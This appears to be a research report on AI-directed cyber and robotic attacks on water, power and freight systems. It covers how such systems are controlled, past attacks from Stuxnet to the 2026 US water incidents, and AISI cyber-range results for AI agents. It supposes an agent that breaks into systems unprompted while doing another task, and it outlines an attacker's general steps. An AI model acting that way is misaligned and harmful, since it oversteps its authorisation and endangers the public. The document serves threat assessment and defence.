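# AI-directed cyber and robotic attacks on critical infrastructure: capability and practical limits

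## How utilities and freight are controlled, and what an attack would have to do

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply electricity, water and fuel and that move people and goods. Computers monitor and run much of it, and someone who breaks into those computers can sometimes disrupt the equipment they control. In an AI-directed attack, an AI system chooses some or all of the attacker's steps. The attack may be a cyberattack, carried out through a network, or a robotic attack, carried out by machines on site such as drones and ground robots. Whether either would succeed depends on how capable the AI is and on how pumping stations, power grids and ports work.

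Engineers divide an organisation's computing into information technology (IT), which handles office work such as email, billing and payroll, and operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, also counts building controls, door-access systems and transport systems as OT.

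### A town's water supply

A small town might pump water from a well into a tower and let gravity carry it to the taps. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment in a repeating cycle. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI attacks on such controllers, divides the cycle into three steps: the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program using those readings and the operator's settings, and sends out new commands. If the water level has dropped below the setting, the PLC starts the pump. As the water rises, the next cycle uses the new reading. Such loops take from milliseconds to minutes and do not need a person to take part.

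The PLC controls the pump's power indirectly. In the typical station that a University of Kentucky guide describes, a low-voltage control circuit closes heavy switchgear, which puts 480 volts on the motor. The station's controller (a remote terminal unit, which does the PLC's job there) also tracks flow, pressure and whether each pump is running, and sends these readings to a control centre.

Operators at a control centre watch and command a plant or network with software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A server requests readings from each site at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and shows them on a screen. The operator can change a setting or stop a pump from the same screen. In a small water system, SCADA can cover well and tank levels, pressure, pumps and chlorine, according to Lahlou's 2002 fact sheet, *System Control and Data Acquisition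 (SCADA)*. Lahlou says small utilities buy it because it soon pays for itself in saved labour and driving. Those savings make remote control hard to give up. Lahlou was already warning in 2002 that hackers could get into SCADA systems that run over the internet.

Remote operators know the plant only through this chain of devices. An intruder somewhere along it could change the commands going out or the readings coming back, and NIST lists both among the incidents a plant may face. False readings can hide a change from operators or lead them to make a harmful change themselves.

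### Where the office meets the plant

OT once ran on specialised hardware with no outside connections. Utilities later moved it onto standard computers and networks, partly so that managers could see production figures and engineers could log in remotely. The resulting systems are usually described with the Purdue model, which CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, use in joint guidance. The model puts sensors and pumps at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA at level 2, site-wide supervision and records at level 3, and the office network at levels 4 and 5. NIST recommends separate credentials for the office and plant networks, and a buffer network between them so that no traffic passes directly. In a plant built this way, an intruder with a stolen office password still has to get past several barriers to reach a PLC.

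Many plants' networks differ from the map. In a bulletin on the July 2026 attacks on US water systems, CISA (2026) pointed to cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed, possibly without anyone documenting them. Such a modem can connect a PLC directly to the internet, letting an intruder reach it without going through the office network.

OT is also harder to keep secure than office IT. NIST puts the lifetime of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years or longer. Staff have to plan an OT outage days or weeks ahead, which delays security updates. Many older systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. Some features of OT also hinder intruders. The communication protocols are often proprietary, the control programs are often custom-made, and running them takes a control engineer's knowledge, which someone skilled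 at hacking office systems may not have.

### Safety systems and manual operation

Where a process can kill people or wreck equipment, engineers usually add a separate safety system that shuts down or limits the process when readings become dangerous. The best-known type, the safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Traditionally, it has no link to the ordinary controls, so a fault in them does not disable it. Some newer designs connect the two and give up part of that separation. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants, so a waterworks may not have one.

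Waterworks have simpler protections. The Kentucky guide describes control valves geared to move so slowly that opening or closing fully can take ten minutes, which prevents pressure surges in the mains. It also describes valves that stay in position if the controller's link fails. These limits are mechanical or electrical, and they apply whether a bad command comes from an intruder or from an operator's mistake.

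Manual operation means running a plant by hand at the equipment when its control computers are unavailable or not trusted. At the pumping station, one switch on a local panel sets the mode. In the "remote" position, the controller runs the pump. The "local" position locks the controller out, and a worker runs the pump with start and stop buttons. This requires someone on site, so a utility with forty sites and six staff cannot keep it up for long. Workers also need to know how to run the equipment by hand, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill.

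According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the extent of the harm in the July 2026 attacks depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation. Stored water also gives a utility time to recover. In Braham, Minnesota, the water tower usually holds two days' supply, and staff had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

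### Electricity has no water tower

A grid has to match supply to demand second by second. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, compares this to running a water utility in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The grid's frequency (60 cycles per second in North America) corresponds to the water level in a tank, but it has to stay within very tight limits. The frequency rises when generators supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less. Small mismatches happen all the time, and the corrections are mostly automatic. Governors on most generating units add power when the frequency drops, and control software adjusts the output of power stations, which the US Department of Energy calls automatic generation control. Neighbouring systems share their reserves, so losing one generator moves the frequency less than it would in an isolated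 system. Losing a large generator is common, and an attacker who switched one off would cause a problem that grid operators already prepare for.

Protective relays add another layer of control by monitoring a line or machine and tripping a breaker when conditions could damage it. Most of them can act without the control centre. If the grid's frequency drops too far, other automatic systems disconnect some customers to keep power flowing to the rest. This begins at half a cycle per second below normal, according to Western Power Pool's *How Northwest Utilities Harness Diversity for Efficient Compliance*. An intruder at the SCADA screen therefore does not control everything that determines whether customers have power.

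The same devices can also spread a failure. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. An expert panel report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of technical causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how each plant that disconnected to protect itself pushed the voltage higher and triggered the next disconnection, until more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation was lost in about 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it was built mainly for low frequency and this was a voltage problem. Parts of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours.

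The blackout shows that a modern grid can fail faster than its operators can respond. It is much weaker evidence that someone could cause such a failure deliberately, because the collapse depended on the state of the whole system that day, including two episodes of oscillation in the half hour before and the operators' corrections to them. An attacker would have to recognise or create a similar state from outside.

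### Freight runs on schedules

A container moves when it has a booking, customs clearance and a place in the terminal's plan. Cranes have PLCs, but most of the systems whose failure can stop a port are ordinary business software. The central one is the terminal operating system, which connects ship loading plans, gate arrivals, equipment and staff, according to Identec Solutions, a vendor to the industry. CESNI (2023), the European committee for inland-navigation standards, lists logistics software, camera and gate systems and container-management applications among the exposed assets of inland ports. It adds that some of those ports still run day to day on equipment with no network connection.

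The attack on Nagoya, Japan's busiest port, shows how little an attacker may need to know about OT to disrupt freight. In 2023 ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays, disabled what Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* describes as the central system controlling all the port's container terminals. The attackers did not have to understand the cranes, yet the port could not receive containers for two days, according to MCAC's *Japan’s largest port hit with ransomware attack*. CPO Magazine reported that trailers queued and some terminals switched to manual operation. Railways are more like utilities because their signals and traction power are OT. In NIST's example of a rail control centre, SCADA can stop a train before it reaches a flooded section.

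### AI agents, harnesses and who is in charge

A language model is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses actions, receives the results and continues toward a goal. CISA and ASD's ACSC also use "AI agent" for systems built on other kinds of machine learning. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and affects how well it performs.

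Zhou and colleagues describe the loop in their own harness, which they call an agent framework. The model picks one action, such as running a short program. The harness's runner checks the action, carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the harness also has to shorten the older history without losing an early clue that matters forty steps later. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise it with no change to the model.

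"AI attack" can mean very different things depending on who makes the decisions. This report distinguishes four degrees of AI direction, a working distinction that isn't taken from any official scale.

- **Advising.** A person carries out the attack and asks a model for explanations, code or translations.
- **Executing under supervision.** An agent carries out steps itself, while a person picks the target, checks the work and approves or corrects it.
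- **Pursuing a human's goal alone.** A person sets the objective and the agent does the rest. The tests by Zhou and colleagues are of this kind, since the researchers supplied the objective and the network access and then left the agent to work.
- **Acting with no human instruction to attack.** Someone gives an agent a different task, and it breaks into a system anyway, for instance because the system holds something useful for that task.

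Evidence about one degree of AI involvement transfers poorly to another. A criminal who gets good advice from a model still supplies the intent, the patience and the judgement about what is worth doing, and an agent working alone would not have that human help.

### The conditions an operation has to meet

A claim that AI could disable a utility bundles together several claims, and most evidence bears on only one or two of them. Each of these conditions needs its own support:

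1. **A foothold**, meaning initial access to some part of the victim's network.
2. **Movement to the control systems.** With an internet-facing PLC this comes free with the foothold. In a well-separated plant it may be the hardest part. For a port, the scheduling software takes the place of the control systems.
3. **Understanding of the process.** One PLC may store a pump command under a name and another under a bare number, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The intruder has to work out which value runs the pump and what the pump does for the town.
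4. **A sustained physical effect**, a change in the process that lasts long enough to matter. A PLC can accept a command that has no bearing on the process, or overwrite it on the next cycle. Zhou and colleagues score an accepted command, a brief disturbance and a lasting one separately for this reason.
5. **Harm that outlasts repair.** If staff restart the plant while the tower is still full, the town may never notice.
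6. **For a coordinated operation, all of this at several places together**, close enough in time that the defenders cannot deal with them one by one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance at each of the five steps from foothold to lasting harm, given success at the step before. The chance of completing all five at one chosen site is 1 in 32, about 3 per cent. An attacker who tries thirty such sites and does not care which one fails has about a 61 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs three particular sites to fail together has about 3 chances in 100,000. Repeated successes against whichever small utilities happen to be exposed are therefore poor evidence that anyone could shut down a chosen city.

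That arithmetic holds only if the sites are independent, and often they are not. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims in July 2026 had similar network set-ups from outside contractors, which may let an attacker use the same method at many sites. One of the main things to find out about any claim of a coordinated attack is therefore how much the utilities have in common.

An attack using robots has additional requirements. The attacker has to own the machines or take control of someone else's, then get them to the site. Anything heavier than a small drone needs a vehicle and usually a driver. The machines need enough power for the whole job and, unless they can finish it without help, a communications link that works despite distance, walls and jamming. They also have to operate reliably in the weather and light at the site, on equipment that may be unfamiliar. Failure is harder to recover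 from as well, because a software agent can often try again a second later, while a drone that crashes into a fence has to be replaced and alerts the guards.

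## Past attacks on utilities and freight: how much was lost and for how long

People attacked industrial equipment through computer networks long before AI agents existed, and the damage they did is a baseline for judging claims about AI. Hackers have cut power to a few hundred thousand customers for a few hours, left apartment blocks without heat for two days and disrupted ports for days at a time. No publicly known attack has blacked out a country, so an AI that did this would far exceed what human teams are known to have done.

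### Attacks built for particular sites

| Attack | Preparation | What stopped | Scale and duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Several years | Uranium centrifuges at one plant | About 1,000 machines, over months | Staff replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Six months or more | Power from three regional companies | About 225,000 customers, one to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
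| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months | One transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the capital's demand, just over an hour | Staff switched to manual control |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Probably years | A petrochemical plant, twice | One plant, no loss of public service | Investigators found and removed the malware |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | About nine months after the likely break-in | Heating and hot water | About 600 apartment buildings, nearly two days | Engineers restored the heating controllers |

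Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was written for a single enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, so the machines failed without an obvious cause. Its makers had to know which motor drives the plant used and how it grouped its centrifuges. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Outside analysts estimated that 1,000 centrifuges were lost, based on the number Iran replaced. The plant went on enriching uranium.

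In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, intruders stole staff passwords at three distribution companies, learned each company's control software, and then opened breakers from the operators' own screens. They also disabled the equipment that carried commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and restore power by hand. Customers had electricity again that evening, but the companies' control centres were still not fully working two months later.

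In 2016 the attackers automated the switching with malware that could issue commands in the grid's own protocols, and the outage was shorter. Dragos, a firm that sells security for industrial networks, later argued that the attackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays so that equipment would be damaged when staff turned the power back on.

Triton was malware that targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led the owner to discover the intruders. The attack caused very little loss of service, but it was probably the most dangerous on the list because workers can die if a plant's safety system is disabled.

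In Lviv, attackers sent commands to heating controllers over a common industrial protocol. The controllers worked from false measurements and pumped cold water through buildings in freezing weather.

### Poland, December 2025

The closest thing so far to a coordinated cyberattack on many energy sites took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. It attributes them all to one actor, whose aim was destruction. An attack on a smaller heat and power plant became known later.

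The attackers hit 30 farms in one day and wrecked the controllers that grid companies use to monitor and command each site. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating and customers lost no power. CERT Polska judges that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. To cause a national blackout, an attacker would have needed to disable many more farms or much larger power stations.

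The large heat plant had shown signs of intrusion since March, and in the months that followed someone copied its password databases and examined its industrial systems closely. On 29 December, attackers launched a program to destroy the plant's data. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people who had broken in earlier. Security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. A modified version failed later that day.

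The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, with much less preparation. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached its network on about 18 December from a wind farm they had already broken into, through a misconfigured mobile-data network. They explored for a week. On the 29th they became active at about 5:30 a.m., and at around 7:00 the steam turbine and its water-treatment system stopped. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and restored the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

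Maintenance was under way at the plant that day, so staff first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack only because it knew about the other attacks, and it then took more than three months to work out what had happened. Without the other attacks, the plant might have recorded the stoppage as an accident. Some attacks with physical effects are probably missing from every count because they were mistaken for accidents.

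The attacker's identity remains disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while Dragos and the security company ESET point to a different group with moderate confidence. The one trace of AI was in the data-destroying script used at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of it. The script's method looks faster than overwriting whole files but is considerably slower.

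### American water systems, July 2026

Seven months later, a cruder campaign affected far more places. Attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of PLCs that utilities had connected to the internet, and operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Turan (2026), citing a warning from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the attacks caused loss of pressure and flooding.

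The published totals variously count water systems, sites or states, and none counts people without water. Minnesota listed more than 30 community water systems as "impacted", which meant only that investigators had found malicious activity there, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Michigan added nine, all still operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI's early figure was at least seven states, though the text of Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) gives it as seven utilities. The number of states later rose to at least a dozen. NBC News reported that more than 100 water and wastewater sites were targeted in July, according to the Greek outlet Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*.

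The effects in individual towns were mostly small. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes what four Minnesota cities disclosed:

- Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water.
- Plymouth lost communications at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and ran them by hand.
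- South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept water flowing after losing some automated controls. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency all the same.

Workers in Braham, Minnesota, noticed the malfunction before any automatic alarm reached them. They isolated the water system and restored a backup, and no one lost water, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

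The most serious case with published details was in Clayton County, Georgia, whose water authority serves 300,000 customers. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that water pressure fell and the authority told people to boil their water. Service was back within hours. There is no public figure for how many customers noticed a change. A fall in pressure can be a health risk even when taps still run, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

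Most of the affected utilities coped by switching to manual operation, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Staffing limits how long a utility can do so. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, which is not known to have been hit in the July attacks, would need more than twice as many staff to run offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). Joshua Corman, who advises utilities on cyberattacks, told CBS News that a hospital without water has to stop working within two to four hours. A short outage could therefore do serious harm if it cut off a hospital's water, although nobody has reported such a case from the July attacks.

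Many news reports call the campaign Iranian, but the public evidence does not firmly establish that. The timing fits, since the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February. On 22 July, US agencies had warned about Iran-affiliated attackers targeting the same kind of equipment, and an industry memo described by Engadget linked the Minnesota attacks to that earlier activity. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, calls the attacks Iranian and "months in the making". But CBS News reported that investigators also considered whether someone was posing as Iran, and in September an FBI official would not comment on the Iranian link (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies*). Iran is the leading suspect, but without a firm attribution it is hard to say how much preparation the attacks took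 or whether the attackers wanted to do more.

The July warning also described a campaign in which, according to The Hacker News, attackers had copied and altered control programs, changed the data shown to operators, and disabled alarm and shutdown logic. These actions are closer to what a damaging attack would require than locking staff out of a device. Officials have not publicly connected the campaign with the Minnesota incidents.

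### A British power station, offline for four days

In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power station for four days in July. The minister responsible has confirmed part of the story, saying that a cyber incident affected a "small-scale energy generator" (Help Net Security, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). His department said the wider electricity system was never at risk (Mint, *Iran-linked hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*).

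The four-day figure comes from the newspaper's sources. The government has not named the site or said what kind of plant it is. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, treats it as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high. If he is right, four days offline may have meant little or no lost generation, because the plant might have been idle anyway. Mueller also thinks that, if press reports are correct, the attackers used AI-generated scanning scripts to find an exposed PLC, but he offers no evidence from the site.

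Most details an analyst would want are still secret. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* notes that the government has not disclosed whether the attackers reached the plant's controls or the operator disconnected it as a precaution. Reaching the controls would be a much greater achievement. In either case, the public lost almost nothing. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* called the site "less than a rounding error" against the grid's capacity.

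### Measuring the loss in customer-hours

One way to compare outages is to multiply the number of customers affected by the hours they went without service. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, which comes to at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The true figure is lower because some customers had power back after an hour.

The accidental Iberian blackout of April 2025 cut power to roughly 35 million customers for up to 16 hours. Assuming the average outage lasted five to ten hours, the loss was 175 to 350 million customer-hours. That is about 130 to 260 times the upper limit for the Ukraine attack, which a skilled team spent at least six months preparing.

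By the same measure, the Polish attacks caused no loss, as far as anyone has reported. In Lviv, about 100,000 people lost heat for two days, according to press reports, which gives nearly five million person-hours. The better-known power cut of 2015 caused a loss of at most about four million, assuming that each electricity customer was a household of two or three people, as is usually the case. Russian missiles and drones have since deprived Ukrainians of far more electricity than either attack on the grid's computers.

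Customer-hours weight an hour's outage the same in April as in January, and the same for a holiday home as for a hospital. Triton scores zero on this measure. But customer-hours are a useful check on stories based on the number of sites an attacker entered, because that number can be large when the loss to the public is tiny.

### Freight fails in the office

Attacks on freight and travel have lasted longer than most attacks on utilities, even though the attackers generally did not touch the machinery.

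| Attack | Preparation | What stopped | Scale and duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Maersk, June 2017 | About ten weeks after the first tampered software update | Booking and terminal software | 17 of 76 port terminals, about ten days to rebuild | Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | About eight days after the first known login | 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline | Nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supply, five days | The company checked the line and restarted it |
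| DP World, Australia, November 2023 | Not public | Truck traffic at terminals in four cities | About 40 per cent of the country's container trade, three days | The company tested its systems and reconnected them |
| European airports, September 2025 | Not public | Shared check-in and boarding software | Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and others, several days or longer | The supplier restored its software |

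NotPetya was data-destroying malware disguised as ransomware. Russian military hackers spread it through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through its copy of the program in Ukraine. Maersk's cranes and ships still worked, but the company had lost the information about where each container was and who was supposed to collect it. Maersk put the cost at up to 300 million dollars. Its chairman later said that staff working by hand had kept the fall in volume to about 20 per cent.

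At Colonial Pipeline, criminals locked computers in the company's office network. An employee found the ransom note shortly before five in the morning, and by 6:10 the company had shut down the entire pipeline. It did so because it could not rule out that the intruders could reach the pumps and valves, though nobody has shown that they could. Drivers then rushed to fill their tanks, and some filling stations were still out of fuel after the pipeline restarted.

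The port operator DP World detected an intrusion and cut its own connection to the internet. Ships could still unload, but trucks could not collect or deliver containers without the systems behind that connection, and about 30,000 containers piled up. The intruders had stolen staff data but had not locked anything, so the disruption came from DP World's defensive measure, which may well have been the right one.

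The airport outage started at Collins Aerospace, an American supplier whose software lets several airlines share check-in desks and gates. A single ransomware attack there disrupted airports in several countries at once because they all depended on that software. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. The attack did not affect planes or air traffic control.

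As at Nagoya, the attackers needed no knowledge of a physical process. Recovery is also slower than at most utilities, where a worker can open a valve by hand. A large terminal cannot track tens of thousands of containers on paper for long, so it has to wait while technicians rebuild the computers. The harm is mostly delay and cost, though it would be more serious if the delayed cargo were fuel or medicine.

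### How many attacks have physical effects

Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Waterfall sells equipment that separates industrial networks from office ones, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its annual reports cover publicly known, deliberate attacks with physical consequences in industry or infrastructure. These include attacks that stop a factory because ransomware has locked its office computers, and attacks that lead an owner to shut down a plant as a precaution. In most of Waterfall's cases, nobody tampered with the industrial machinery.

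The firm had counted 76 attacks for 2024, but the drop to 57 is weak evidence that the danger is falling. The total depends on what victims disclose, and an industry representative told CBS News that American water utilities have no federal duty to report a hack. A bakery that closed for a day and a campaign against dozens of towns would also each count as one attack.

### Why wide attacks tend to be shallow

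An attacker who searches the internet for one type of controller will find it wherever a utility or contractor has left it exposed. The same attack then works at many sites with almost no extra effort. But the attacker does not learn from the search which controllers run equipment and which only monitor it, so the results look random. Some sites flood, others lose a signal, and at many nothing happens that a resident would notice.

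Locking operators out is also a poor way to do lasting harm, because staff quickly notice and the pumps, valves and hand switches are still intact. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) cites the security company Tenable, which says small utilities keep falling victim because they have little money, no dedicated OT security staff, and equipment that anyone on the internet can reach. Those are good reasons to expect more such attacks, but not more damaging ones.

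Attackers who wanted a particular physical result had to learn how a particular plant worked, and little of that knowledge applied to the next plant. They also could not rehearse on the real equipment, which may be why even well-prepared operations went wrong. The Triton malware triggered a shutdown that led to its discovery, and the 2016 attack on Ukraine's relays failed. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers could not connect to some of the motor drives, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance.

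Publicly known damage is an imperfect guide to what attackers could do, because some hold access without using it. In 2023, intruders were inside the public utilities of Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, which worked on the case, reported that a group linked to China had been there for more than 300 days and had collected information about the operational technology (OT) without disrupting anything. A state might save that kind of access for a war. The outages so far show what attackers have chosen to do and managed to do, and better-prepared operations may not have been used yet.

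### Does standard equipment remove the need to prepare?

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, has argued that unfamiliar equipment protects plants less than it used to. Plants once ran on one-off combinations of hardware and software, so an attack on one was useless elsewhere. Operators now increasingly buy the same controllers, with the same software components, and connect them with the same protocols, so an attacker can build one tool and use it in several industries. Lee's best example is Pipedream, a toolkit that could work with controllers from several manufacturers. Dragos and US agencies disclosed it in 2022, before anyone was known to have used it for an attack.

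Later evidence supports part of Lee's argument, though his firm sells protection against such attacks. The Lviv attackers used a common protocol. The Polish farms shared equipment models and often still had factory-set passwords, and the same methods worked at one site after another. The attackers seem to have prepared their corrupted controller software elsewhere, since it carried a version number that none of the farms was using. At the smaller heat plant, a turbine stopped eleven days after the attackers got in, while the 2015 attack in Ukraine took at least six months.

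Standard equipment makes controllers easier to break or stop, but it is much less help to an attacker in predicting how the process will respond or keeping it from recovering. The Polish farms kept generating without their controllers, and the heat plant's staff could restore theirs from backups. To burn out a turbine or contaminate a water supply, an intruder would still need to know that plant's limits and which protections could prevent the damage.

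Dragos's 2026 report, summarised by TechTarget, describes several groups mapping how plants control their processes and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Dragos reads this as the removal of the last practical barrier between access and physical harm. The activity is alarming, but it also suggests that attackers still need details about individual plants, even when the equipment is standard.

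Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries in the same article that AI could use publicly available technical drawings and process manuals to teach control loops to anyone with a motive. An attacker can learn from a public manual how a controller works, but usually not which pump it runs in Braham. That information is in the utility's own drawings, emails and control programs. The intruders in Poland looked for this kind of material, searching stolen mailboxes for documents about SCADA and changes to OT networks. If AI shortens the preparation for a deep attack, much of the time saved would probably come from reading such files faster than a human team can.

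## Can AI break into a network unaided?

To steal a utility's drawings and control programs, an intruder first has to get into the network that stores them. In tests, AI agents can now do much of this without help. Several have taken over simulated company networks, and in December 2026 testers reported that two models had taken over a network built to resist attack. No security team was trying to stop those two models, so the result is strong evidence about unmonitored networks but much weaker evidence about monitored ones.

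### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has published some of the most detailed results. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a system's weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

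A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where it can safely run a whole attack.

"The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as a standard one that gives the model ordinary hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

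Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Part of the attack goes through ordinary IT systems, so an agent can fail before reaching the industrial equipment.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never completed | No result given |
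| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, but its results were uneven. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than a typical attempt by Opus 4.6. Most of the gain over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete attempts.

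The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that this did not show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it never reached that part. A month later, a version with the same name completed the range. AISI calls it a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved state of the same model, so a model's name alone does not identify which version the testers ran.

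### What three successes in ten can support

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate. If the attempts are independent, a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard method that suits small samples, runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The result could have come from a model that usually fails or one that usually succeeds.

The newer version's six successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 31 to 83 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the first. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. Its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because the earlier version had never finished that range.

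These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts at one network. Ten attempts at The Last Ones don't show how the model would do on a different company's network. Even a single completion, though, shows that the model can carry out an attack of that length.

A low success rate protects a victim less if the attacker can fail unnoticed and try again. At 30 per cent per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, and at 11 per cent they give 44 per cent. Attempts are also cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's cost for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 as about 85 dollars. But if the first failure brings in a security team, the attacker may get only one attempt.

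### The cyber time horizon and its ceiling

AISI tracks the speed of progress with a separate set of narrower tasks, and measures each by how long it would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. From a model's results, it estimates the model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes. This is the expert's working time, and the model may take more or less.

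In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Dropping any one model from the data leaves the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software-engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. This supports AISI's estimate only indirectly, because software engineering is a different skill.

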